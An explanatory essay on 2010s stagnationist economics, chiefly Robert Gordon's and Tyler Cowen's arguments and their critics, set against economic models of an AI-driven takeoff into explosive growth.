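# Stagnationist economics of the 2010s and the idea of an AI takeoff

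## What had happened to growth by the 2010s, and what would an AI takeoff change?

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the goods and services a country produces. In the 2010s several prominent economists argued that growth in the rich countries had slowed for lasting reasons. Their views can be called "stagnationist", though they disagreed about the cause. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University held that the greatest inventions could happen only once. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University wrote that rich countries had already taken the easy gains. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, blamed chronically weak demand rather than a lack of new inventions. In the same decade a much smaller group of economists and AI researchers asked what would happen if machines could do nearly all human work, including research. In some of their models, growth became far faster than any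 on record.

Both groups started from the same historical statistics, but some of their disagreements arise because writers chose different ones, so it matters how each is defined.

### What economists measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. Statisticians adjust it for inflation to compare years. GDP per person is the usual measure of living standards. It equals labor productivity, which is output per hour worked, times the hours that the average person works. When the growth rates of productivity and hours are small, they add up to roughly the growth rate of GDP per person. GDP per person can therefore rise because an hour of work produces more or because people work more hours. Hours cannot keep rising, since there are only so many hours in a week and so many people who can take a job.

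Why would an hour yield more? Workers may have more equipment, or more schooling and experience. Whatever growth remains after an economist has allowed for both is total factor productivity, or TFP. Growth accounting is the arithmetic for splitting growth up in this way:

growth of output per hour = *a* × growth of capital per hour + (1 − *a*) × growth of skills per hour + growth of TFP

Here *a* is the weight of capital in production, which economists commonly set near one third. Suppose output per hour grows 2.0 percent a year in an invented economy, while capital per hour grows 3.0 percent and skills per hour 0.3 percent. Capital contributes a third of 3.0, or 1.0 percentage point. Skills contribute two thirds of 0.3, or 0.2 points. That leaves 0.8 points for TFP.

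Nobody observes TFP directly. It includes the effects of better designs, but also those of better management, the movement of workers from badly run firms to good ones, and errors in the data. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015), a survey by the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones, cites an older economist's label for TFP, the "measure of our ignorance". Weak TFP alone therefore doesn't show that invention has dried up.

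Jones divides up growth differently. Firms buy much of their new equipment because better technology has made it worth buying, so he credits that equipment to TFP and counts capital separately only when it outgrows output. In the invented economy, capital outgrows output by 1.0 point a year. The rearranged formula multiplies that gap by *a*/(1 − *a*), here one half, so capital contributes 0.5 points. Skills now count in full, at 0.3 points, and TFP accounts for the remaining 1.2. This method attributes 60 percent of the same growth to TFP, up from 40 percent.

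### Why lasting growth comes from technology in Solow's model

Economists care so much about this remainder because of a model by Robert Solow of MIT, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on growth. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (Solow 1956), people save and invest a fixed fraction *s* of output, while the labor force grows at a fixed rate *n*. When machines are scarce, saving builds capital faster than the labor force grows, so output per worker rises. But each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before, and therefore less new saving, while there are always more workers to equip. If *k* is capital per worker and *f*(*k*) is output per worker, the change in *k* is *s f*(*k*) − *nk*, which shrinks to zero where the two terms are equal. Saving is then just enough to give new workers the same equipment as the old ones, and output per worker stops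 rising. A higher saving rate raises the level at which output per worker settles, but doesn't keep it growing indefinitely.

If technology improves so that the same capital and labor yield *g* percent more every year, output rises, saving rises with it, and the stopping point keeps moving up. Output per worker then grows at roughly *g*/(1 − *a*) percent a year for as long as the improvement continues. Solow concluded in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), that permanent growth of output per unit of labor "depends entirely on the rate of technological progress in the broadest sense".

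In the invented economy, TFP growth of 0.8 percent supports lasting growth of 1.2 percent, and rising skills add 0.3 percentage points for as long as schooling keeps improving. The remaining half point comes from capital growing faster than output, and diminishing returns will gradually shrink that contribution to zero. Growth will therefore fall from 2.0 percent to 1.5 percent even if invention doesn't slow, and to 1.2 percent if schooling also stops improving.

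Solow's 1956 paper includes an exception in which capital stays so productive, and people save so much, that capital and output per head rise without limit. This requires capital to stay highly productive even with very little labor to work with it, which seems implausible for looms and trucks but less so for a machine that can do a worker's job.

### The American record

The United States usually stands in for the technological frontier, because countries behind the frontier can grow fast just by copying. Stagnationists most often had in mind figures like those in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (Gordon 2018), which are average annual growth rates, in percent, for the whole US economy.

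| | 1920–1970 | 1970–2006 | 2006–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3.71 | 3.17 | 1.35 |
| Hours of work | 0.89 | 1.42 | 0.38 |
| Output per hour | 2.82 | 1.75 | 0.97 |
| Output per person aged 16 and over | 2.46 | 1.75 | 0.35 |

Output per hour doubles in about 25 years at the first of the three productivity growth rates, 40 years at the second, and about 72 years at the third. Gordon began and ended each period in years with similar unemployment rates, all between 4.6 and 5.2 percent, so that booms or slumps would not distort the averages.

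Slower invention explains only part of the slowdown in this table. After 2006, output growth fell by 1.82 percentage points. Slower growth in hours accounts for 1.04 points of that, as the population aged and grew more slowly and fewer people took part in the labor force. Slower productivity growth accounts for the other 0.78. After 1970, productivity growth had fallen by more, 1.07 points, but output growth hardly slowed because hours grew faster as women entered paid work in large numbers and the baby-boom generation came of age.

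Measured growth also depends on which sectors are counted. Official headline productivity figures usually cover nonfarm business, which excludes government, and show faster growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), which compiles them, puts growth at 1.5 percent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, compared with an average of 2.1 percent since 1947. That is still a slowdown, but a milder one than a fall from 2.82 to 0.97 percent.

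Growth in GDP per person looks even steadier over a longer period. Jones finds that it averaged around 2 percent a year for nearly 150 years, with average income rising from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. The rate was 1.76 percent from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. Income per person fell by nearly a fifth in four years during the Great Depression, but it later returned to its earlier trend. On this longer view, growth was unusually fast in the half century after 1920, and the slowdown that followed was partly a return to normal. Gordon's comparison makes the decline look steeper because it starts in 1920, about when the fast period began.

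The decline was also uneven. In Jones's growth accounts for private business, which credit induced capital to TFP, TFP contributed 3.2 percentage points a year from 1948 to 1973 but only 0.8 from 1973 to 1990. Its contribution rose to 2.3 points in 1995–2000, when computers and the internet were spreading through business, then fell to 1.1 in 2007–13. An average for 1970 to 2006 hides both the slump and the recovery. A forecast extrapolated from 1990 would have missed the boom that started five years later, and one extrapolated from 2013 could be wrong in the same way.

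Jones attributed much of the weak growth after 2007 to the recession. But some estimates date the TFP slowdown to about 2003. By those estimates, it began four years before the financial crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused it. This early slowdown gave the stagnationists their best chance to make their case.

### What a takeoff would change

A general-purpose technology spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and others include the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. Each changed daily life, yet the long-run growth rate stayed near 2 percent. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that nobody is 100 million times more productive than in the 1970s, even though a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to then.

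This may mean that even great technologies do little to the growth rate. Or growth might have faded without them, and it took a long run of great inventions just to hold it at 2 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) raises this second possibility in discussing the same essay. If so, AI could be as important as electricity and the growth figures would still look ordinary.

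An AI takeoff is a fast, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. In economics, the term means the jump in growth that would follow. New ideas would raise output, more output would pay for more AI systems, and those systems would find more new ideas. The growth rate would keep rising because each round of this loop would speed up the next. An ordinary useful technology raises the level of output, but its effect on growth fades. One that made a country 20 percent richer over twenty years would add about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing afterward.

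Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the total output of all countries. That is about ten times the average rate since 1900, which is about 3 percent a year. These figures are for total output, while the 2 percent figure for the United States is per person.

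Growth rates are easier to grasp when compounded over time. At an annual growth rate *g*, written as a decimal, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The last two columns give output as a multiple of its starting level.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 70 years | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.35 | 1.81 |
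| 5 percent | 14 years | 2.08 | 4.32 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 51 | 2,620 |

Most of the stagnation debate was about the growth rates in the first two rows. After 30 years, a country growing at 2 percent is about a third richer than one growing at 1 percent from the same start, which would pay for many more pensions and hospitals. Growth of 5 percent would be about twice as fast as the fastest period in Jones's table of US growth per person, and would raise an income of $50,000 to about $216,000 in 30 years. At 30 percent, with a constant population, the same income would reach $131 million, a figure so large that the statistic might no longer mean anything. A takeoff would not need to last 30 years to matter. Five years at 30 percent would multiply output by 3.7, more than 60 years at 2 percent would.

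Growth has jumped before, though never to 30 percent a year. Jones tabulates estimates that income per person in western Europe and the United States grew 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.24 percent from 1820 to 1900, and 1.94 percent over the following century. A person in 1800 who extended the trend would have forecast near-stagnation and been wrong by an order of magnitude. Davidson calls the forecast of continued steady growth the "standard story" and the forecast of renewed acceleration the "explosive growth story". He gives the standard story more weight for the near future because the recent data are better. Over longer horizons, the older data count for more. The record includes both 150 years of steady growth and several thousand years of acceleration, so choosing between the forecasts also requires an argument about what causes growth.

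### The main works, 2010–2020

By late 2013, talk of diminished growth prospects was common enough for Equitable Growth's *Is Growth Getting Harder?* (2013) to bring together three recent contributions, by Cowen, Gordon and the policy writer Brink Lindsey. The first list begins with these three.

On slow growth and its causes:

- 2011: Tyler Cowen, *The Great Stagnation*
- 2012: Robert Gordon, *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*
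- 2013: Brink Lindsey, *Why Growth Is Getting Harder*
- 2014: Lawrence Summers, *U.S. Economic Prospects*
- 2016: Robert Gordon, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*
- 2020: Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

On whether AI or other forces could make growth accelerate:

- 2013: Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*
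- 2015: William Nordhaus, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*
- 2016: Robin Hanson, *The Age of Em*
- 2019: Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*
- 2020: David Roodman, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*

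## Why did Robert Gordon think the great inventions had run out?

In 2000, when American productivity was growing quickly and commentators spoke of a "New Economy", Robert Gordon began to argue that computers were less important than earlier great inventions. He was still making the case in 2018. His argument combines two independent claims. The first is that the inventions of the late nineteenth century changed life more than anything since, and that most of those changes could happen only once. The second is that aging, schooling, inequality and debt would keep most people's incomes from growing much, even if invention continued at its recent pace. His best-known number comes from the second claim, so it isn't evidence for the first.

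### A test for the computer

Gordon (2000), in *Does the ‘New Economy’ Measure up to the Great Inventions*, asked whether computers and the internet had changed life and work as much as the inventions of 1860 to 1900. He sorted those inventions into five clusters. Electricity brought light, factory motors and household appliances. The internal combustion engine brought cars, trucks and aircraft, and with them suburbs and supermarkets. Chemists learned to rearrange molecules into fuels, plastics and medicines. The telephone, phonograph, radio and cinema brought news, voices and entertainment into the home or the neighborhood. Running water, indoor toilets and sewers cut disease.

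Gordon's statistics covered the boom of the late 1990s, when output per hour in private business outside farming grew 2.82 percent a year between the end of 1995 and the end of 1999. He attributed 0.54 percentage points of that growth to the boom itself, since firms take time to add hours when sales surge, and treated only the rest as lasting. Nearly all of the lasting improvement came from factories that made durable goods, above all computers and telecommunications equipment. In the remaining 88 percent of the economy, which had bought most of the computers, total factor productivity growth had slowed.

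Gordon argued that so much computer equipment had yielded so little because computers got faster every year but the people using them didn't. By a price index that adjusts for speed and memory, his $1,000 computer was worth about $70,000 at 1983 prices. That was 28 times what he had spent on a computer in 1983, yet he typed and thought no faster. Word processing had brought its big gain early, when people stopped retyping whole pages to fix a mistake, and later versions added less and less. Some economists expected the benefits of computers to arrive after a delay, as they had with the electric motor, but Gordon thought the greatest benefits had come a decade or more earlier.

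This reasoning fits a tool that needs a person at the keyboard to do anything useful. A program that did the typing and thinking itself would not have the same limit. Gordon thought machines were unlikely to replace people so completely. He wrote that commercial aircraft would "always need two human pilots" and that trucks would always need at least one driver.

### Eighty-one years against eight

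The productivity boom ended about four years later, which Gordon took as vindication. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Gordon (2012) placed the episode in a history of three industrial revolutions. The first, from 1750 to 1830, produced steam engines, cotton spinning and early railroads. The second, from 1870 to 1900, produced electric light, the internal combustion engine, and running water with indoor plumbing. The third began around 1960 with mainframe computers and led to the personal computer, the web and the mobile phone. These dates mark when the main inventions appeared. Their effects took far longer to spread, at least a century for the first two revolutions.

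Output per hour in the whole American economy grew 2.3 percent a year from 1891 to 1972, as people put the inventions of the second industrial revolution to use. Growth slowed to 1.4 percent from 1972 to 1996, rose to 2.5 percent from 1996 to 2004 as firms adopted the internet, and fell to 1.3 percent from 2004 to 2012. Gordon therefore credited the second industrial revolution with 81 years of fast growth and the third with eight.

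He also extended the earlier productivity trends to 2012. If productivity had kept growing at its slow 1972–96 rate, an hour of work would have produced $49.60 in 2005 dollars. At the 1948–72 rate, it would have produced $83.20. It actually produced $53.90, so the internet boom had closed only about 13 percent of the gap between the two trends.

The figure of eight years understates how long computers raised output, because it counts only the years when growth stayed above its new, lower rate. Gordon himself notes that long before the web, telephone companies printed bills from punch cards, airlines computerized their reservations, and banks installed cash machines. Without these uses, he writes, growth between 1972 and 1996 would have been even slower.

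Within the 81 years, GDP per person grew slowly from 1906 to 1928, just when American cities were acquiring electricity, cars and plumbing. It grew fastest from 1928 to 1950, through a depression and a world war. Gordon calls the slow stretch a puzzle and suspects faulty measurement. If he is right and the statistics missed that much of the wave of invention he ranks highest, low figures after 2004 are weaker evidence that invention had faded.

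### Changes that could happen only once

Gordon thought productivity growth slowed after 1972 because Americans had by then made most of the improvements that the second industrial revolution allowed. He argued that many of these improvements could happen only once. In 1870 Americans lived in rooms that froze in winter and baked in summer, and a century later they could keep a room at 72 degrees Fahrenheit all year. The country went from 75 percent rural to 80 percent urban. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of the Boeing 707 in 1958, and airliners have since flown a little slower to save fuel. In 1885 the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year while carrying 35 tons of water, and running water ended that work. Gordon writes that the improvements left after 1970 were refinements, such as central air conditioning in place of window units.

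To make audiences feel the difference, Gordon asked them to choose between two options. Under option A, they could keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop with access to Amazon, but could use nothing invented since. Under option B, they could have everything from the following decade, including Facebook, Twitter and the iPad, but would have to haul in their water, carry out the waste, and walk to an outhouse at three in the morning in the rain. People laughed because the answer was obvious. In 2000, Gordon had imagined people in Minneapolis making a similar choice between indoor plumbing and the internet.

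The choice shows that plumbing is worth more to people than ten years of electronic devices, but it is a poor guide to future growth. Option B takes away an entire system that American cities spent about forty years installing, while Option A gives up only the latest decade of computing. Someone in 1890 would surely have given up every invention of the 1880s, including the power station and the motor car, rather than fire or the plow, yet the fastest growth in American history was still to come.

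### How 1.8 percent became 0.2 percent

The 2012 paper ends its forecast with what Gordon calls an "exercise in subtraction". He starts with 1.8 percent a year, the growth rate of GDP per person between 1987 and 2007. He assumes that innovation will continue at the pace of those two decades, which included the internet boom, and considers that generous. Then he subtracts the effects of six "headwinds", forces that slow growth regardless of innovation.

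| Step | Reason | Growth left, percent a year | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Innovation continues as in 1987–2007 | 1.8 | GDP per person |
| Demography | Baby boomers retire, so hours per person fall | 1.6 | GDP per person |
| Education | Americans' schooling stops rising | 1.4 | GDP per person |
| Inequality | The top 1 percent takes a growing share | 0.9 | Consumption per person, bottom 99 percent |
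| Globalization | Outsourcing and imports hold down wages | 0.7 | Consumption per person, bottom 99 percent |
| Energy and environment | Energy taxes rise | 0.5 | Consumption per person, bottom 99 percent |
| Debt | Households repay loans, taxes rise and benefits fall | 0.2 | Consumption per person, bottom 99 percent |

The last column matters most. The first two subtractions lower the growth of GDP per person to 1.4 percent, the forecast for 2007–27 that Gordon had already made in 2006. From the inequality step onward, he instead forecasts the consumption of everyone outside the top 1 percent. He bases the size of that step on household incomes between 1993 and 2008, which grew 1.3 percent a year on average but 0.75 percent for the bottom 99 percent. The gap of 0.55 points is income that went to the richest households and is still part of GDP.

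As Gordon says, repaying debt wouldn't necessarily slow GDP either. If everything in the table came true, GDP per person could still grow by 1 percent a year or more. Over 50 years, annual growth of 1.4 percent would double the average income, while growth of 0.2 percent would raise it by about a tenth.

Gordon gives reasons but no calculations for the effects of globalization, energy and debt. He picked the final figure of 0.2 percent before he had the steps, for "shock value", because British income per person had grown at about that rate between 1300 and 1700. He adds that the particular numbers don't matter, and that any figure below 1 percent would be a historic decline from the 2 percent or so of the previous 150 years. But an earlier chart in the paper shows growth in GDP per person falling to 0.2 percent by 2100. The subtraction reaches that number only by switching to the bottom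 99 percent, so it can't support the chart.

*Robert Gordon's Cassandra World* (2014), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, complained that Gordon's follow-up paper announced the demise of American growth but was really about the after-tax incomes of low and moderate earners. That is a fair criticism of Gordon's title, but a forecast that most people's living standards will hardly rise would still be alarming if it were right.

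The inequality step looks smaller in some later data. Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, compares several measures of the gap, this time for the bottom 90 percent. Average after-tax income for all adults grew 0.33 percentage points a year faster than theirs from 1970 to 2014, but only 0.25 points faster from 2000 to 2014.

Gordon also shortened his list of headwinds. His 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, keeps inequality, education, demography and debt, but drops globalization and energy as separate headwinds. He concludes there that these four, together with slower innovation, mean that median disposable income will "barely grow at all" (quoted in Mokyr 2017, *The Past and the Future of Innovation*). Yet in VoxEU's *Distinguishing between secular stagnation and slow long-term growth*, he attributes the coming slowdown to headwinds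 rather than technology, which he assumes will advance about as fast as it had for four decades. His position is easiest to follow if the great loss of technological momentum came around 1970. His forecast mostly extends the slower pace since then and subtracts the effect of the headwinds.

### What he expected from robots and AI

In the 2018 working paper, Gordon tried to explain why productivity growth slumped between 2006 and 2016 even though the number of patents the United States issued rose 27.9 percent, a faster increase than in the decade before. He attributed this partly to the growing number of researchers behind each advance, and partly to the kinds of invention he expected. He thought new materials, molecular biology and renewable energy would do less for productivity than the switch from typewriters and card catalogs to computers had done. He thought 3-D printing, driverless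 vehicles, robots and AI might do more over the next 25 years, but that their effect would be "evolutionary", with no sudden jump in productivity and no mass loss of jobs.

Gordon drew his evidence from test results, surveys and his own observations. 3-D printing suited small batches, such as dental crowns, better than making 17 million vehicles a year. A 2016 *Consumer Reports* review found that driverless cars could not yet handle parking lots or unmarked rural roads in the dark, and snow could hide lane markings. Even a self-driving truck would need someone to carry the parcels to the door.

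Robots had worked in car factories since 1961, but when Gordon played a game he called "find the robot" in shops, restaurants, hotels and hospitals, he saw none. At a Pentagon contest in 2015, robots had to climb steps, turn a valve and use a power drill, and the winner took 45 minutes to do chores that take a person ten minutes at most.

Gordon argued that AI was "nothing new" either. It answered customer service calls, recommended books on Amazon and searched for legal precedents. It had already replaced most travel agents and some young lawyers, one task at a time, and in radiology it mostly worked alongside doctors. Executives polled by the consulting firm McKinsey said that big data and advanced analytics had so far raised revenue or cut costs by less than 1 percent. The Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had warned in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs could disappear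 within 20 years, but Gordon pointed out that the economy added 10.1 million jobs over the next four years.

His description of what AI could do is now badly out of date. By late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, so software can now handle many of the road conditions that seemed out of reach in 2016. The claim made in 2000 that trucks would always need a driver now looks doubtful.

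Some of Gordon's other observations have held up better. Airliners still fly with two pilots, and a self-driving van does not carry a parcel up the steps. He was also right that a technology can impress people for years before it affects a company's financial results. But a poll about the analytics of the mid-2010s provides little evidence about systems with far wider abilities. The ten million jobs added during a recovery from a deep recession were also weak evidence about machines that hardly any employer had yet bought.

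### Brynjolfsson and McAfee's objections

Gordon's leading opponents on technology were Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both then at MIT. When the 2012 paper appeared, ITIF's *No More Growth?* (2012) already described a vigorous debate in which Brynjolfsson expected strong productivity growth and Tyler Cowen expected stagnation. Gordon and Brynjolfsson debated each other at the TED conference in early 2013 and later bet on productivity growth in the 2020s.

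At TED, Brynjolfsson argued that computers might take as long to raise productivity as electric motors had. Factories had electric motors for about 30 years before their productivity rose much, because managers at first kept the layouts they had designed around steam. Gordon had rejected this comparison in 2000, writing that commercial computers had already existed for nearly 50 years and, unlike the first electric motors, had worked well from the start. The disagreement depends partly on whether AI is the latest stage of computing, in which case the wait for productivity gains has been very long, or a new general-purpose technology, in which case it has only recently begun.

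In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Brynjolfsson and McAfee also challenged the idea that inventors use up a fixed stock of possibilities. They argued that most inventions combine older ones, so each new one gives inventors more parts to work with. The engine was still available for other inventions after it was used in the car, and digital technology has produced many more parts. This is a good reason to doubt that the supply of ideas is shrinking, but having more possible combinations doesn't guarantee that people will find the valuable ones quickly.

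Another objection was that GDP leaves out most of what people gain from free digital services. *Understanding the Growth Slowdown* (Lindsey, 2015) collected essays from both sides, including Brynjolfsson and McAfee's "Computing Bounty: GDP and Beyond". Gordon accepted the point but replied that GDP had always missed such gains, including the far greater value of refrigeration and of children surviving infancy. For mismeasurement to explain the growth record, it would have had to worsen after 1970, improve after 1996 and worsen again after 2006. This is a strong argument against mismeasurement as an explanation for the whole pattern since 1970, but it is weaker for the years after 2006 alone, when free services and smartphones spread together.

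### Mokyr's ladders and the 6 percent reply

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, had a broader reason to expect more great inventions. In a 2018 essay, which *Explorations in Economic History* published directly after Gordon's, he argued that technology gives scientists better instruments, and better science then leads to new technology. Even if inventors have already made the easy inventions, better science lets them make harder ones. The telescope, microscope and barometer made much of the scientific revolution possible. X-ray crystallography, a way of working out how the atoms in a crystal are arranged, helped reveal the structure of DNA. Computers and lasers now play the same part in many fields. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $95 million in 2001 to about $1,250 in 2015.

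Mokyr also doubted the productivity figures. He thought the errors were growing because hard-to-measure services such as health care were taking up more of the economy, and that past growth was overstated because nobody had been charged for pollution. In his example, a wind farm that makes electricity at 15.5 cents a unit replaces a fossil-fuel plant that makes it at 15 cents. Standard accounting records a fall in TFP of about 3 percent, even though the new plant no longer damages the climate.

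Mokyr expected AI to spread slowly, as steam power had. An observer in 1775 could have called the steam engine "nothing new" and said it had had little effect so far. Mokyr also found it inconsistent to worry both that machines would replace workers and that output per worker would hardly rise.

The argument about instruments explains how discovery can continue, but it doesn't yield a growth rate. Mokyr admits that theory is little help in deciding whether useful knowledge will run into diminishing returns, and says only that the evidence for diminishing returns so far is unpersuasive. Even he may have been too cautious about AI. He thought it might become the world's best research assistant "even if it will never become the world's best researcher". That is hard to defend now that AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

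Mokyr had written that technology could change life in the foreseeable future as much as it had in the century and a half since the Civil War. Gordon replied with a calculation that took the foreseeable future to be 50 years. Output per hour has grown about 2 percent a year since 1865, which multiplies it by about 19 over 150 years. Matching that increase in 50 years would require growth of about 6 percent a year, with output per hour doubling every 12 years. In Gordon's own figures, the fastest growth over any half century was 2.82 percent a year.

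But Gordon chose the 50 years "for the sake of argument". Over 100 years, the same change would require growth of about 3 percent a year, close to the American rate between 1920 and 1970. Mokyr was also writing about how people live, and he had just explained why he distrusted productivity statistics as a measure of that. So the calculation doesn't refute him, but it does show how much growth an optimistic forecast requires once someone attaches a date to it. Even the 6 percent a year needed over 50 years is far below the 30 percent that defines explosive growth.

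### Does "only once" rule out a new kind of invention?

Every invention happens only once. In the 1840s the telegraph cut the time needed to send a one-page message from New York to Chicago from ten days to five minutes, at about a hundredth of the cost. Gordon wrote in 2000 that no current development had sped up communication by as large a factor. Someone in 1870 could have used the same reasoning to conclude that the great gains in communication were over, before the telephone, radio and television were invented. Applied to the railroad, it would have ruled out the car.

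In his 2012 paper, Gordon warns against predicting that innovation will end, recalling that Western Union, the telegraph monopoly, dismissed the telephone in 1876. His examples show that particular gains can't recur. To conclude that gains of similar size can't recur, he must also assume that the inventions of 1870 to 1900 met the greatest human needs and that comparatively little remains to improve.

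That premise has some merit. Light, warmth, clean water and the survival of infants matter more than most of what people have bought since. Life expectancy rose three times as fast in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second. But some of Gordon's "natural limits" are limits of cost. From 1976 to 2003, Concorde carried passengers at more than twice the speed of a 707, and airlines gave it up largely because it was expensive to run.

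By Gordon's own account, large parts of the economy are nowhere near a limit. He writes that the digital revolution had less effect on manufacturing, construction, mining, transportation, education and health care. These industries can still improve, unlike the temperature of a room already at 72 degrees. Computers mostly could not do the work. Inventing a machine that could would also be a one-time change, and it could be bigger than the move from the horse to the car.

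The 2000 paper contains a better argument for slower growth, which Gordon took from the economist Jack Triplett. An economy with 10 products grows by a tenth when it adds one, but an economy with 100 has to add 10 to grow at the same rate. American output in 2000 was more than 40 times what it had been in 1880, so an invention that added as much output as the telephone once did would now add far less to the growth rate. New kinds of invention can still appear, but they have to be larger or more numerous every decade to keep growth from slowing.

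## What was Tyler Cowen's great stagnation, and how did it differ from Gordon's?

Tyler Cowen agreed with Gordon that American living standards had improved more slowly since the early 1970s, but he expected the slow period to end within about twenty years. In his newspaper column *Innovation Is Doing Little for Incomes* (2011), Cowen compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in 1905 and saw electricity, cars, flush toilets and antibiotics spread. He had seen nothing comparable since his birth in 1962, even counting the personal computer. He had just published the full argument as *The Great Stagnation* (2011), an e-book of about 15,000 words. The Week reported that the columnist David Brooks thought it might be the most debated nonfiction book of the year so far.

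### Three kinds of easy gain

Cowen argued that the United States had grown by picking "low-hanging fruit", meaning easy gains that eventually run out. In a review for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economist David Henderson lists three: free land, technological breakthroughs, and bright children with little schooling.

Schooling is the most convincing of the three. In 1900, 6.4 percent of Americans of high-school age graduated. The share peaked at about 80 percent in the late 1960s and slipped to about 74 percent. College attendance rose from a quarter of one percent of Americans to 40 percent of those aged 18 to 24. A country can make these gains only once, and Cowen wrote that the marginal college student of 2011 struggled to write clear sentences and do basic arithmetic. Gordon's education headwind is based on the same facts.

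Land is the least convincing of Cowen's explanations. If scarce land were holding back growth, landowners should be taking a larger share of income, but Henderson found that rents fell from 6–8 percent of national income in the early 1900s to 2.2 percent in 2009. Cowen also says cheap land had run out by about 1900, some seventy years before the slowdown.

Cowen's evidence on technology came partly from a count by the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who divided the number of innovations each year by world population. The ratio peaked in 1873 and later fell by about 60 percent. Henderson pointed out that population had quadrupled in the meantime, so the number of innovations per year had risen by 60 percent. Everyone can use the same invention, so the total matters more for living standards than the number per head. Cowen also cited an estimate by Charles Jones that 80 percent of growth between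 1950 and 1993 came from applying already discovered ideas, in ways that would be hard to repeat.

### The typical family's income

Gordon built his case mainly on output per hour, while Cowen relied on median income, the income of a family in the middle of the distribution. In *Median-itis and The Great Stagnation* (2011), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, Cowen noted that inflation-adjusted median income more than doubled between 1947 and 1973 but rose only 22 percent in the next 31 years.

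The sociologist Lane Kenworthy set the median beside GDP per family. Asymptosis' *It’s Not the Innovation, It’s the Distribution. Lane Kenworthy on Tyler Cowen* reproduces his annual growth rates, in percent:

| | 1947–1973 | 1973–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per family | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Median family income | 2.7 | 0.7 |

Growth of the median fell by 2.0 percentage points, while growth of GDP per family fell by 0.9. Slower overall growth can therefore explain a little less than half of the slowdown for the typical family. The rest came from a widening gap between the typical family and the average.

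Cowen's best-known estimate is that median family income, which was $64,000 in 2007, would have been over $90,000 if it had kept growing at its earlier postwar rate. But $90,000 is roughly what the median would have reached if it had kept pace with GDP per family after 1973. At its own earlier rate of 2.7 percent, it would have reached about $126,000. The gap between $64,000 and $90,000 therefore reflects distribution, and only the gap between $90,000 and $126,000 reflects slower growth.

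Arnold Kling (2011), an economist who blogged at Econlib, concluded that the Great Stagnation was really a "Great Redistribution". He reasoned that running out of easy gains should slow GDP per person as well as median income. Cowen answered that recent inventions had narrower benefits. His example was the Kindle, which was a real improvement for people who read a lot, but which the median American didn't own. He added that the total amount of innovation "remains quite high".

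That could explain why the median lagged behind the average, but it is hard to reconcile with Cowen's statement in the book, quoted in Yamamura's *systemic slowdown*, that Americans were "at a technological plateau". Henderson also complained that Cowen gave examples of inventions for the well-off but no totals. Erik Brynjolfsson offered the opposite diagnosis when he appeared with Cowen on American public television. Econlib reported his argument that new technology was raising the value of skilled workers and hurting people with only a high-school education. On that view, the median lagged because technology was changing work so much.

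Total factor productivity (TFP) gave Cowen better evidence of a slowdown in invention than median income did. In Marginal Revolution's *The history of U.S. productivity, in a nutshell* (2011), he observed that his critics preferred to attack the median and were reluctant to discuss TFP, which pointed to the same conclusion. Kling's objection doesn't apply to TFP, because how a country divides its income has no direct effect on it.

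### Did the median really stall?

Russ Roberts, Cowen's colleague at George Mason, thought median income was misleading. In Cafe Hayek's *my challenge to tyler* (2011), he argued that rising divorce had lowered it. If a couple earning $30,000 and $40,000 divorces, one household with $70,000 becomes two with a median of $35,000, though neither person's pay has changed. Low-skilled immigration can also lower the median without making anyone poorer.

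Calculated Exuberance's *Household Stagnation* (2011) summarizes figures from the economist Terry Fitzgerald that show how much this matters. Between 1976 and 2006, the share of households made up of married couples fell from 64 to 51 percent. Income rose 42 percent for married couples and 56 percent for women living alone. Median income per person grew by around 50 percent.

Cowen replied to Roberts in Marginal Revolution's *Russ Roberts asks for a response on TGS*. He argued that shrinking households couldn't explain the slowdown, because household size had also fallen quickly in the 1960s, when the median was growing fast. Immigration was too small to explain it either. If official figures overstated inflation, they had probably overstated it more before 1973, so correcting them would make the earlier period look even better. Employers did spend more on health insurance, but a 9 percent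 rise in its cost in one year didn't show that workers were 9 percent better insured.

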